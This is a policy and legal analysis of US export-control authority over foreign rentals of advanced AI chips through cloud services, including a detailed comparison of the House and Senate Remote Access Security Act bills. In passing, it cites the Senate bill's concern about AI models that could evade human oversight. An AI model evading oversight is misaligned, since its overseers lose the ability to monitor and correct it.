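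A cloud provider therefore could not count on five justices to apply the major questions doctrine. Its facts would also be weaker than the importers', because the tariffs applied to nearly all imports and involved Congress's power to tax, while a rule on large rentals to restricted customers would affect part of one industry. Congress has also let the executive branch license exports for decades. A rule covering all foreign customers, or all software used over the internet, would look much more like a major question.

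The ordinary statutory interpretation in the tariff case is a bigger threat to BIS, because all six justices in the majority joined it. They read "regulate" in light of the words around it. In ECRA, the words around "transmission" are "shipment", "sending" and "taking", all of which describe something leaving the country. The majority also reasoned that when Congress means to grant tariff powers, it does so explicitly. A court could reason the same way about services, which Congress named in the Arms Export Control Act and in ECRA's provisions on weapons support. This reasoning is a much smaller threat to end-use conditions, because ECRA includes the phrase "a change in the end-use".

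### Who could sue, and over what

A provider with a good argument may still struggle to get a court to rule on it. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts most functions under ECRA from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. Congress had included the same exemption in ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the National Academies noted that no other major export control statute had one at the time.

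The exemption prevents a provider from using the APA to bring the usual claims against a regulation, such as that BIS failed to ask for public comment, ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons. BIS could therefore put its November 2026 rule into effect on the day of publication and take comments afterward. The exemption also hinders complaints about consultation inside the government. Section 4813 calls for the Commerce Department to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments when it uses its general powers. But S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

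Companies can still bring constitutional claims. They can also argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but courts have made this very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA barred the company's APA claims and that its *ultra vires* claim required a plain violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition. The Supreme Court was similarly strict about *ultra vires* claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

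This matters a great deal for IaaS because ECRA neither authorizes nor expressly forbids controls on services in general. A provider might persuade a judge that BIS had misread "export" and still lose, because a misreading does not necessarily violate a specific prohibition. The provider's best response would be that the definition of "item" is itself a clear limit. The most likely plaintiff would be an American company that lost sales. A Chinese customer with no presence in the United States could claim few constitutional rights there.

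A company could also wait to challenge the rule until the government enforces it against the company. Section 4821 preserves a formal hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, and a defendant in a criminal case could argue that the rule was invalid from the start. The judge in a criminal case would have more reason to consider the best reading of the statute. But individuals who willfully violate ECRA face up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would test the rule this way. A rule that exceeded ECRA could therefore remain in force for years, which is one reason the statute may be broader in practice than its text.

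### Emergency powers as an alternative

The President could avoid the argument about exports by using IEEPA, which covers the "use" of, and "transactions involving", any property in which a foreign country or its national has an interest. A Chinese company that leases a cluster in Virginia very likely has an interest in it. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. IEEPA therefore reaches Case A more easily than ECRA does. Case C is harder to reach because a Singaporean provider using its own property abroad is usually outside US jurisdiction, although Treasury could threaten to sanction it.

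To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The cyber emergency behind the 2024 customer identification proposal might not be enough for a ban on AI training, since most training has nothing to do with hacking. A new declaration about foreign access to computing power would be legally safer.

The tariff ruling does not prevent the government from using IEEPA to ban renting chips to Chinese companies. The Court held that IEEPA does not authorize taxes, but it described the statute's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and such a ban fits that description. IEEPA would give the government clearer statutory language to rely on, but it has no exemption like section 4821. Providers could therefore generally challenge a Commerce or Treasury rule under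 the APA, and the government would have to defend its reasoning in court.

IEEPA also contains an exemption, often called the Berman Amendment, that bars the President from using the law to regulate or prohibit trade in "informational materials", such as publications and films. The exemption does not cover exports that the government controls on certain national security grounds. In 2020, the Commerce Department used IEEPA to ban hosting and other services for TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal district courts blocked the restrictions, largely because they indirectly regulated the exchange of informational materials.

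Renting out bare chips for AI training is less like publishing than running a video app is. Treasury also limits the exemption to materials that already exist, and a model does not exist until the customer has trained it. The argument for exemption would be stronger if the customer rented computers to run a news site or distribute films. A rule limited to large clusters of advanced chips would cover few such customers, and BIS could exempt them.

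Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code bars the department from using ECRA to control the export of any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The section has an exception, but it concerns an exemption other than the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks this section when it calls the Berman Amendment a limit that the EAR lack. The department therefore cannot avoid that limit by switching from IEEPA to ECRA. The switch may even help a publisher or film distributor that lost its cloud service, because section 4813(b) is the kind of specific prohibition that an *ultra vires* claim requires.

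## Ways to write cloud services into the regulations

Even with clear authority over rented computing, BIS would still have to decide what requires a license. It could treat remote use of a chip as an export of the chip, add computing capacity to the control list as a separate item, or leave the definition of an export alone and require a license to supply the service. The table shows how each design would work. The "de minimis" rule leaves foreign-made products outside the EAR if they contain only a small share of controlled US parts.

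| | Redefine export | Classify computing capacity | License the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Whoever gives the customer access to the chip | Whoever sells or resells the capacity | The provider |
| What triggers it | A restricted customer gets remote use of an advanced chip | More than a listed amount of capacity goes to a controlled destination or customer | The provider supplies IaaS on advanced chips to a restricted customer |
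| De minimis rule | Applies to the hardware, as now | Needs a way to value the US share of an hour of computing | Does not apply to the service |
| License exceptions | Those for the chip carry over unless BIS excludes them | BIS chooses which ones apply | BIS writes new ones |
| In-country transfers | Include remote use | Include resale within a country | Keep their present meaning |

### Treating remote use as an export

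BIS could amend the definition of an export to include giving a restricted customer the ability to run software on an advanced chip, with matching changes for reexports and in-country transfers. It already counts transferring control of certain spacecraft as an export. Because coverage would depend on the chip, the rule would apply to both the US provider in Virginia (Case A) and the Singapore-owned provider in Malaysia (Case C).

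The amendment would have to name the provider as the exporter. Otherwise, the customer might count as the exporter under the reasoning in BIS's 2009 opinion, because the customer benefits most from the transaction. The *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024) relied on that opinion to argue that customers, not providers, should submit any information BIS requires. Making customers responsible would work badly for a license requirement, because a company in Shanghai has little reason to ask BIS for permission and BIS can do little to punish it for not asking.

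License requirements based on the control list generally apply regardless of what the exporter knew, so a provider deceived by a shell company would have exported chips without a license. BIS could add a knowledge condition or protect providers that had carried out specified checks.

In-country transfers would be the hardest part to draft. In 2023, a commenter argued that sending a machine to a repair shop in the same country was not a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, because it considers repair, storage and destruction to be uses of an item. But it said repairs at the authorized user's own site are not transfers if that user keeps possession and control of the machine. A cloud provider also keeps possession of its chips, so BIS would have to explain why remote use should count as a transfer when on-site repair does not.

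The new definition would also have to be narrow. If every remote user counted as a new end user, a data center in Saudi Arabia, where advanced chips require a license, might need new authorization whenever it reassigned chips from a bank to a university. A definition that covered all foreign users could apply to a Chinese student who uses a university cluster in Ohio. Limiting the change to restricted customers would avoid both problems.

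Existing license exceptions would also be hard to apply to cloud services. In October 2023, BIS created License Exception NAC, which lets exporters send certain less powerful advanced chips to China after notifying BIS. If remote use became an export, cloud providers could presumably use the exception too. But the notification form has a field for quantity, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) complained that even chip sellers often do not know the final quantity when they file. Cloud providers would probably find it harder still to give a quantity, because a customer's use can change every hour.

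### Treating computing capacity as an item

A new entry on the control list could cover computing capacity from advanced chips once it exceeds a stated amount. That limit could apply to the whole rental, whereas 3A090 describes a single chip. The entry would also bring resale under the familiar concept of reexport, so a Singaporean reseller that bought capacity in Virginia and sold it in Shanghai would be reexporting it.

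The main drawback is that BIS could not easily limit the change to AI chips. If computing capacity were an item, ordinary web hosting from a server in Texas would presumably fall under EAR99, the category for items not on the control list. It would rarely need a license, but providers would have to check every hosting customer against the Entity List and the embargo rules. BIS could write an exclusion for everything below the new entry's threshold, but that would exempt most of the industry the change had brought under the regulations.

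BIS would also need to rethink the de minimis rule. An hour of computing in Malaysia depends on American-designed chips, but also on Malaysian electricity, buildings and staff, so BIS would have to decide how much of the price counts as US content. It could avoid this calculation by writing a new version of the foreign direct product rule that treats computing as the product of the chip.

### Requiring a license for the service

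BIS could instead add a section to part 744, which contains its end-use and end-user controls. The new section would require a license to supply IaaS on advanced chips to a restricted customer. The requirement could apply only to US persons, which would leave out Case C, or to anyone who supplies the service using chips subject to the EAR. SIIA called it essential that any restrictions apply equally to US and foreign providers, which favors the broader version.

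This design fits cloud computing best because the provider could move a customer from one machine to another without that counting as a transfer, and the obligation would last as long as the service. BIS could define the service without changing the meaning of "export" for every other product. It would have to decide how to treat a cluster in which only some chips are subject to the EAR. The simplest rule would count only those chips.

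BIS would also have to write its own exceptions. These could cover emergency medical research, cybersecurity work and, if the rule depended on where customers are, the Chinese offices of American companies. Without them, BIS would have to consider these cases one license application at a time.

### Service controls already in use

The US government has licensed military services for decades. Under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a "defense service" includes helping a foreign person design, make, repair, operate or use a defense article, whether in the United States or abroad. This help can require approval even if the American company uses only public information. The company normally applies for a technical assistance agreement, which names the parties, describes the work and can cover several years.

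BIS could borrow both features. A rule that covers giving a restricted customer the use of an advanced chip would apply even if nothing crossed a border, so it would cover Case A. A license modeled on a technical assistance agreement could name the customer, cap the size of the cluster and last as long as the contract. The comparison is less useful for small rentals. Defense contractors negotiate with a limited number of customers and usually know that their product is military, while a cloud provider may open thousands of accounts a day without speaking to anyone.

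US sanctions on Russia come closer to covering ordinary commercial computing. Executive Order 14071 lets the Treasury Department ban US persons from supplying any category of services to people in Russia. Treasury applied it to quantum computing services in September 2022. The June 2024 *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*, issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers most US sanctions, added information technology consulting and design services. It also added support and cloud-based services for software used to manage businesses or to design and manufacture products.

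OFAC (2024) defines cloud-based services as the supply of software and related services over the internet, including software as a service. Whether its Russia ban applies to a cloud service depends on what the software does. The ban covers a provider that hosts a Russian factory's design software, but a provider that only rents out chips for AI training is not obviously supplying software the ban covers. To control cloud access to advanced chips, BIS would need to define the service by its hardware.

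OFAC kept or added exceptions for services it did not want to stop. According to RegAlert's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), the ban excludes services to entities owned by US persons and software that the Commerce Department has authorized. OFAC also issued general licenses for such things as medicine and internet communications. Anyone who meets the terms of a general license can carry out the transaction without applying. BIS could use license exceptions in the same way.

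The European Union has banned the supply of computing power itself to Russia. Since November 25, 2025, EU companies may not provide the Russian government or Russian entities with high-performance computing, including access to graphics processors, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025). The ban also covers access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them. According to the law firm Willkie, EU companies need prior authorization to provide these services even to their own Russian subsidiaries.

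The EU ban is the clearest evidence that a government can control rented AI chips as a service. Because the EU acted through sanctions, the ban also weakens CSET's objection that allies would need to overhaul their export control laws to follow the United States. But the ban was part of the EU's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia over its war in Ukraine, and many European companies had already left Russia by then. A similar ban on China would affect far more customers and would need the agreement of governments that want to trade with China. The EU ban also provides little evidence of how well providers can detect customers who hide their identity.

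### BIS's question in October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for advice on infrastructure as a service (IaaS) when it tightened the chip controls in October 2023. A commenter on the previous year's rule had warned that Chinese users could move their computing jobs to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern. But it formally asked about customers of any nationality who use IaaS to develop large "dual-use AI foundation models" (general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses). It suggested thresholds based on a model's number of parameters, its training data or the computing used to train it. It also asked how providers could recognize such work and comply without unnecessary changes to their business.

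Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argued that BIS could control cloud computing more precisely than chip shipments. An exporter loses control of a chip after shipping it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider can measure each customer's use and stop it at any time. Heim and Egan therefore opposed a ban on whole countries and proposed to concentrate on the largest AI projects:

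- Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose computing exceeded 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14110.
- US providers could not supply that much computing to companies on the Entity List.
- Every six months, providers would report how much computing they had sold to each region, so that the government could notice unusual growth in smaller rentals.

If new models proved dangerous, the government could quickly extend the ban to other customers. Heim and Egan expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first and report the results of their safety tests under the same executive order. That part of the plan lost its basis when the order was revoked in January 2025. Cutting off access quickly also has limited value if the customer has already trained and downloaded its model.

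The industry groups wanted narrower controls. BSA (2023), which represents business software companies, asked BIS to reaffirm its advisory opinions. It accepted that controls might be justified for military users and companies on the Entity List, but only where they used the chips for military purposes. Under Heim and Egan's plan, a listed company would lose access to very large amounts of computing, whatever it used the computing for. Their plan would be easier to enforce because a provider can check a customer's name much more easily than how the customer uses the computing.

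SIIA doubted that BIS needed new rules. It wrote that providers generally cannot see what customers run, because customers encrypt their data and treat their training methods as trade secrets. This is a strong objection to two of the thresholds BIS had suggested, parameter count and amount of training data. It is much weaker against a threshold based on the amount of computing used, because providers already record chip types and hours for billing.

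Heim and Egan also described ways to tell, without reading a customer's code, whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. During training, many chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little outside the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic often falls at night. Heim and Egan presented these indicators as early research, and a customer that knew about them might try to disguise its traffic.

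CSET (2024) recommended no new controls on US providers' sales to Chinese customers. In its view, the October 2023 rule had already addressed the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centers abroad. It found little public evidence that companies in China were training leading models on foreign clouds, and noted that Chinese data laws could make this difficult. It also argued that the United States would lose useful information about Chinese AI development if these customers left.

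CSET expected demand to grow if the chips available abroad pulled further ahead of those in China. In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cited reports that China might be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. CSET's view that the problem was small is therefore out of date. However, US providers would also lose more from a ban because the market is larger.

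None of these four respondents supported a general ban on Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule nevertheless uses the headquarters test, which covers commercial companies with no known military connection.

### Bare machines, platforms and models

A rule limited to renting bare hardware would be easy to avoid, because the provider could instead offer a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the customer controls much like a physical one. AI chips usually serve one customer at a time, as Heim and Egan note, so a customer with a virtual machine may have whole chips to itself. The usual definition of IaaS includes both bare hardware and virtual machines.

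Managed training is a harder case. The customer supplies data and settings, while the provider chooses the machines and keeps the software running. This is often called platform as a service, and a rule that named only IaaS might not cover it. IAPS warned that a company could use a managed platform to train the same model it would otherwise have trained on rented machines. It proposed covering platforms that let customers "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

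The word "operate" could cover many ordinary business tools. BSA pointed out that some sales software lets customers train small models to predict which deals will close. These services do not give customers enough computing power to build a large general-purpose model, so BSA wanted BIS to exclude them. BIS could do this by setting a quantity threshold instead of deciding which products count as platforms. A managed service would then need a license only if it let the customer direct as much computing on advanced chips as would require a license if rented directly.

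Access to a finished model needs separate treatment, because the customer does not decide how to use the underlying chips. A rule on model access would have to account for what the model can do, such as finding security flaws, and a chip threshold is a poor measure of that. The EU ban covers both models and computing, but BIS could leave out model access without weakening its control on training. It would need to state that this exclusion does not apply to customers who use a model service to train or substantially retrain a model.

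BIS must also decide which hardware and software to cover. Limiting the rule to AI chips would match the problem most closely. Covering the whole control list would extend it to remote use of other sensitive items, including some chip-design software. IAPS preferred that legislation cover the whole list, which would give BIS room to adapt. A regulation can start with AI chips alone because BIS can amend it later.

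### Location, incorporation or headquarters

The Russia sanctions on cloud services apply to people located in Russia. A similar location test for China would be easy to understand, but a Beijing company could avoid it by renting through its Singapore subsidiary, and an American company's office in Shanghai would need a license. The headquarters test would cover the subsidiary and exempt the American office, but it would require more investigation.

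BIS also asked about this test in October 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted "headquartered" to mean organized under the laws of Macau or a D:5 country. It asked whether exporters could rely on a customer's website, whether they had to check again later, and whether BIS would be lenient about honest mistakes. A company's place of incorporation appears in public records and rarely changes. But Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so the association's definition would exempt them unless BIS looked at other facts.

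SIIA proposed counting only majority ownership by a company headquartered in a D:5 country. A Singapore company owned by five Beijing companies, each holding 20 percent, might then be unrestricted. BIS could add their shares together, but it would also have to consider voting agreements and the power to appoint directors.

SIIA and BSA wanted BIS to publish the names of the customers it was worried about. Companies already screen customers against government lists, so this would add little work. But a new subsidiary would be free to rent until BIS found and listed it. A list works best in addition to a headquarters test. BIS could use it to settle doubtful cases and to name companies whose owners have moved their headquarters out of China.

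### Counting chips, clusters or operations

A rule could apply to rentals of even a single advanced chip. It would be simple, and a company could not avoid it by dividing a rental among providers, as in Case D. But it would require licenses for students, small businesses and others whose computing gives them no strategic capability. A threshold for the whole cluster would not affect small users. BIS set such a threshold in November 2026, at about 760 H100s.

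A cluster threshold has to specify which machines count together. The EAR already do this for supercomputers by setting a minimum computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet. A volume limit would work poorly for cloud computing because fast fiber can link chips in different halls. BIS could instead add up all the computing capacity a provider makes available to one customer and its affiliates at the same time.

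Heim and Egan's threshold measures the total amount of computing. The basic calculation is:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer wants to train a model using 10^26 operations in 60 days on H100s. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of this peak.

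1. Sixty days contain 5,184,000 seconds.
2. One chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 5,184,000, or about 2.05 × 10^21 operations.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 48,800 chips.

Heim and Egan reached almost the same result, at least 48,000 chips. The job would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $350 million at their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. Very few customers could buy that much without the provider noticing. According to Heim and Egan, customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the provider.

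This threshold is far less strict than the one in the November 2026 rule. At the same 40 percent, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about 39 days to perform 10^24. BIS would therefore have to lower the threshold roughly a hundredfold to cover a two-month rental of that size.

The provider's bill lists the hours used, but not how close the chips came to their peak speed. At full speed, H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 28 million chip-hours instead of 70 million. Using 8-bit numbers, which doubles their operations per second, could cut that to 14 million. A workable rule would assign each type of chip a fixed number of operations per hour, regardless of how efficiently the customer used it.

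A threshold based on a customer's total computing use also has to specify the period it covers. If the total never resets, a company that runs a modest chatbot for years may cross the threshold without training anything. If it resets every month, a customer can stay under the threshold by spreading a training run over several months. Counting each training run separately would be fairer, but providers often cannot tell where one run ends and another begins.

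Heim and Egan suggested issuing warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cutting off any customer that reached it without passing identity checks. That would be late for a license requirement, because AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a customer that lost access at 99 percent could finish the job elsewhere. A provider that reserves a large cluster for a customer for months knows the maximum computing it is selling, so BIS could require the license when the parties sign the contract.

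The main way around either kind of threshold is to divide the work among providers. CSET noted that developers may be able to do this with training, so that no single provider sees the full amount. Heim and Egan proposed that providers compare encrypted customer lists in a way that reveals only the customers who buy nearly the threshold amount from more than one of them. In Case D, the comparison would find nothing if each subsidiary used a different name, so the providers would have to compare ultimate parents instead.

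### Contracts already signed

Large customers may reserve chips for several years, so a new rule could interrupt many existing contracts. BIS could exempt those contracts, end them immediately or allow a transition period. A full exemption would let customers secure years of computing by signing before the rule took effect. BSA, however, stressed that companies commit to buildings and equipment months or years in advance.

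The Russia sanctions offer several models for timing a ban and handling existing contracts. The US cloud ban of June 12, 2024 took effect three months later, on September 12, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Over 300 New Russia Sanctions Issued*. The EU allowed about a month for AI and computing services. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025), EU companies may not sign new contracts in certain Russian special economic zones, but in Alabuga and Technopolis Moscow, which support the war effort, the ban also covers existing contracts.

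BIS usually prefers short transition periods for chip controls. It wrote in 2023 that delaying its 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Cloud customers can use a notice period to finish training a model and download it, even though they cannot stockpile hours of computing. BIS could limit this by capping the number of chips available to a restricted customer from the first day, while giving the customer longer to retrieve its stored data and move ordinary business systems to another provider.

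## The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute over BIS's authority by adding remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS would still have to write a rule or notify a particular company before anyone needed a new license. The House has passed one version, and the Senate has a narrower one.

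### Two attempts in Congress

The House first passed a version of the bill in September 2024. The Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended in January 2025, so it had to be reintroduced. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2683, on April 7, 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0.

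The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no amendments from the floor, so nobody could propose a narrower definition there. Every speaker in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supported the bill.

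Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, on December 17, 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the full Senate appears not to have voted on either version.

In June 2026, Lawler tried to attach the House text to the annual defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it almost every year. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also called for a yearly report on how the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force uses AI. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and Lawler's is not among the more than 300 amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the defense bill on July 22.

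Negotiators could still have added the text later, in the compromise defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports, the compromise contains three other bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act on sales of advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act on chip smuggling, and the MATCH Act on exports of chipmaking equipment. The summary does not mention the Remote Access Security Act. This suggests that negotiators left it out but does not prove it, because a summary could omit parts of such a broad bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions and covers subjects as distant as forests and water projects. If the Remote Access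 Security Act does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse like its predecessor.

### How the House bill defines remote access

The text passed by the House, in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access by five elements:

- A foreign person gains access to an item.
- The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
- The item is subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA.
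- The access is through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The third element is very broad. It covers advanced chips and also EAR99 items, which are not on the control list. Software also counts as an item, so a person who uses a program on a remote server may be accessing the program as well as the machine. The bill does not define "access", which leaves BIS to decide whether someone who types a question into a chatbot has accessed the AI model, the chips that run it, or neither.

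"Foreign person" covers people and companies of any foreign nationality, including Canadians and Britons. It can also apply to foreigners inside the United States, such as a Chinese engineer in California who logs in to a server in Virginia. But it would not cover a Beijing company's Delaware subsidiary, because a company organized in the United States is not a foreign person. BIS could still regulate access by the parent's employees in Beijing. The definition would be harder to apply if only Americans logged in and sent the results to the parent.

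The congress.wiki summary also mentions a power to add other forms of remote access by regulation. The text the House passed contains no such power, so the summary may describe an earlier version. BIS would have some flexibility anyway, because the phrase "including the internet or a cloud computing service" gives examples of network connections without limiting the term to them. But it could not cover access without a network, such as when a customer visits the data center.

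### Whose negligence counts

The four mental states are standard terms in American criminal law. Someone acts purposefully if they intend a result and knowingly if they are aware of it. A reckless person consciously ignores a substantial risk. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

As the bill is worded, these terms describe the foreign person's access. That makes little practical sense, because a customer who rents a cluster nearly always does so on purpose, so the terms would exclude almost nobody. The drafters probably meant them to cover providers too, since other parts of the bill refer to "the provision" of remote access. If so, the terms matter most when a provider rents to a customer that hides its Chinese parent company.

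Suppose a Singapore company asks to rent 800 H100s. Its shareholder is a Cayman Islands company whose parent is in Beijing. A provider that learns about the parent and signs the contract anyway acts knowingly. One that receives a credible warning about the parent and decides not to investigate is at least reckless. One that never thinks to ask who owns the Cayman company is negligent if a reasonable provider would have asked, even though it may lack "knowledge" as the EAR define it. A provider that asks for every document a reasonable provider would want and receives convincing forgeries has not been negligent, so on this reading its mistake would fall outside the definition.

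A negligence standard is stricter than the knowledge standard in most end-use controls but more lenient than the rule for listed items, which usually applies regardless of what the exporter knew. BIS could write rules that require more than negligence, such as knowledge. The bill also states that its definition does not lower the mental state needed for a criminal conviction, which is willfulness under ECRA.

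### The finding of serious risk

The bill would give BIS a power to control remote access without requiring anyone to get a license. Although it would amend ECRA to say that the President "shall control" remote access, nothing meets the legal definition of "remote access" until the Secretary makes the required finding. The bill sets no deadline for that finding and names no chips, customers or countries.

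The bill requires a finding about "the use of the item" but does not specify how narrow that finding must be. The Secretary might find that any use of H100s by foreigners could pose a serious risk, or only that large training runs by restricted customers could. A narrow finding would be easier to defend, although the bill requires only that the use "could" pose such a risk.

A court would probably review the finding lightly, because the new power would share ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. A provider would have a much better case if the Secretary made no finding, since BIS would have ignored an explicit condition on its power.

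The Secretary would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed of planned rules, but the committees could not veto them. The information would include the risk each rule addresses, how the rule would reduce that risk, and its effect on the economy.

### Licenses and penalties

The House bill mostly adds "remote access" to existing parts of ECRA. BIS could require licenses for remote access, attach conditions to them and refuse applications. It could also tell particular companies by letter that they need a license, as it does for exports. The bill refers both to people who remotely access items and to people who provide that access, but it does not specify which of them must apply, so BIS would have to assign responsibility in its rules.

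The bill would also extend ECRA's existing protection for publications, films and similar materials, so BIS could not control remote access to them.

The usual ECRA penalties would apply, with a maximum civil fine per violation of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a 30-day rental of 800 H100s at about $1.15 million, the maximum would be about $2.3 million. Renting eight H100s for a day at the same rate would cost $384, but the maximum would still be at least $300,000. BIS often imposes less, but a small provider would face a much larger possible fine relative to its sales than a large one.

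BIS could also bar violators from accessing controlled items remotely or providing such access. A ban could deter a foreign customer with no US assets more than a fine would, at least if the customer depends on American clouds and cannot easily return under another name.

### The Senate's narrower version

The Senate bill limits remote access in several ways that the House bill does not. The table draws on Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on IAPS, and on summaries from the legislative tracking sites PolicyRisk and Congress Docket.

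| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| Risk | Serious risk to national security or foreign policy | A similar finding, with three examples of high-risk uses |
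| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |
| Reporting | Keep two committees informed of planned rules | Briefings, plus a public report within a year |

The Senate bill's three examples are surveillance that undermines human rights, AI training that enables dangerous systems, and access to tools for offensive cyber operations. The dangerous systems include models that could help build weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or evade human oversight. Training an ordinary commercial model in Beijing does not clearly fit any of the three examples, so the Secretary would have to explain why it posed a similar risk.

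The list of users may also be too narrow. IAPS describes it as covering an entity located or headquartered in one of the named countries, or a person subject to that country's jurisdiction. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company does not clearly fit either category. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem because it is based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The Senate list also omits some D:5 countries, such as Belarus and Venezuela.

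IAPS criticizes the Senate bill mainly for its definition of cloud infrastructure services, which covers only Infrastructure-as-a-Service as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it. NIST's definition covers only services that let customers run any software they like, including their own operating system, so it excludes managed training platforms.

IAPS proposes adding NIST's definition of Platform-as-a-Service, in which customers run their own applications on software the provider maintains, and explicitly naming managed AI services. It arranges the alternatives in a grid of three choices of items by three choices of cloud services. The table below uses that grid to give examples of what BIS could regulate under each combination.

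| Items | Infrastructure only | Infrastructure and platforms | All services, including software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Renting H100s | Managed training on H100s | A finished AI model running on H100s |
| Anything on the control list | **Senate bill:** renting some quantum computers | **IAPS proposal:** managed platforms that use listed hardware | Using listed chip-design software |
| Anything subject to the EAR | Renting an ordinary web server | Hosting an ordinary business application | **House bill:** using online bookkeeping software |

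The middle option fits the problem best because it covers managed training, which the Senate bill would miss, without giving BIS power over ordinary software. It would still need language to include foreign subsidiaries, which could otherwise fall outside the bill however it defines the service.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that export controls should apply whether a customer buys or rents a chip. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." McCormick and Wyden made the same argument for the Senate bill, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed both versions for the same reason. The argument is persuasive for large training runs but less persuasive when applied to every item under US jurisdiction, because many of those items are useful only to someone who physically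 has them.

A second argument for the bill is that it would let BIS act without strained readings of older statutory terms. BIS could require a license for renting chips in Virginia without claiming that the chips had left the country. Companies would benefit too, because they could see where BIS's power came from and what BIS had to find before using it. Huizenga also valued the flexibility the bill would give all administrations. A list of chips and thresholds written into a statute would go out of date quickly, while BIS can revise a regulation.

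Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, argued that President Trump had abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing its limits on remote access. The November 2026 rule has since addressed part of this complaint. Amo also said that the bill "demands that the administration act". This overstates the bill's effect, because the Secretary could leave the power unused by making no finding.

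### Objections

The most serious objection is that the House bill could cover ordinary software services. Many online businesses rely on BIS's 2014 opinion that letting a customer run a program remotely does not export it. The bill would let BIS require a license for a foreigner's use of such a program if the Secretary found a serious risk. Supporters can reply that ECRA already lets BIS control exports of almost any product, and that BIS requires no license for most exports. The Secretary is also unlikely to find that an accounting program poses a serious risk.

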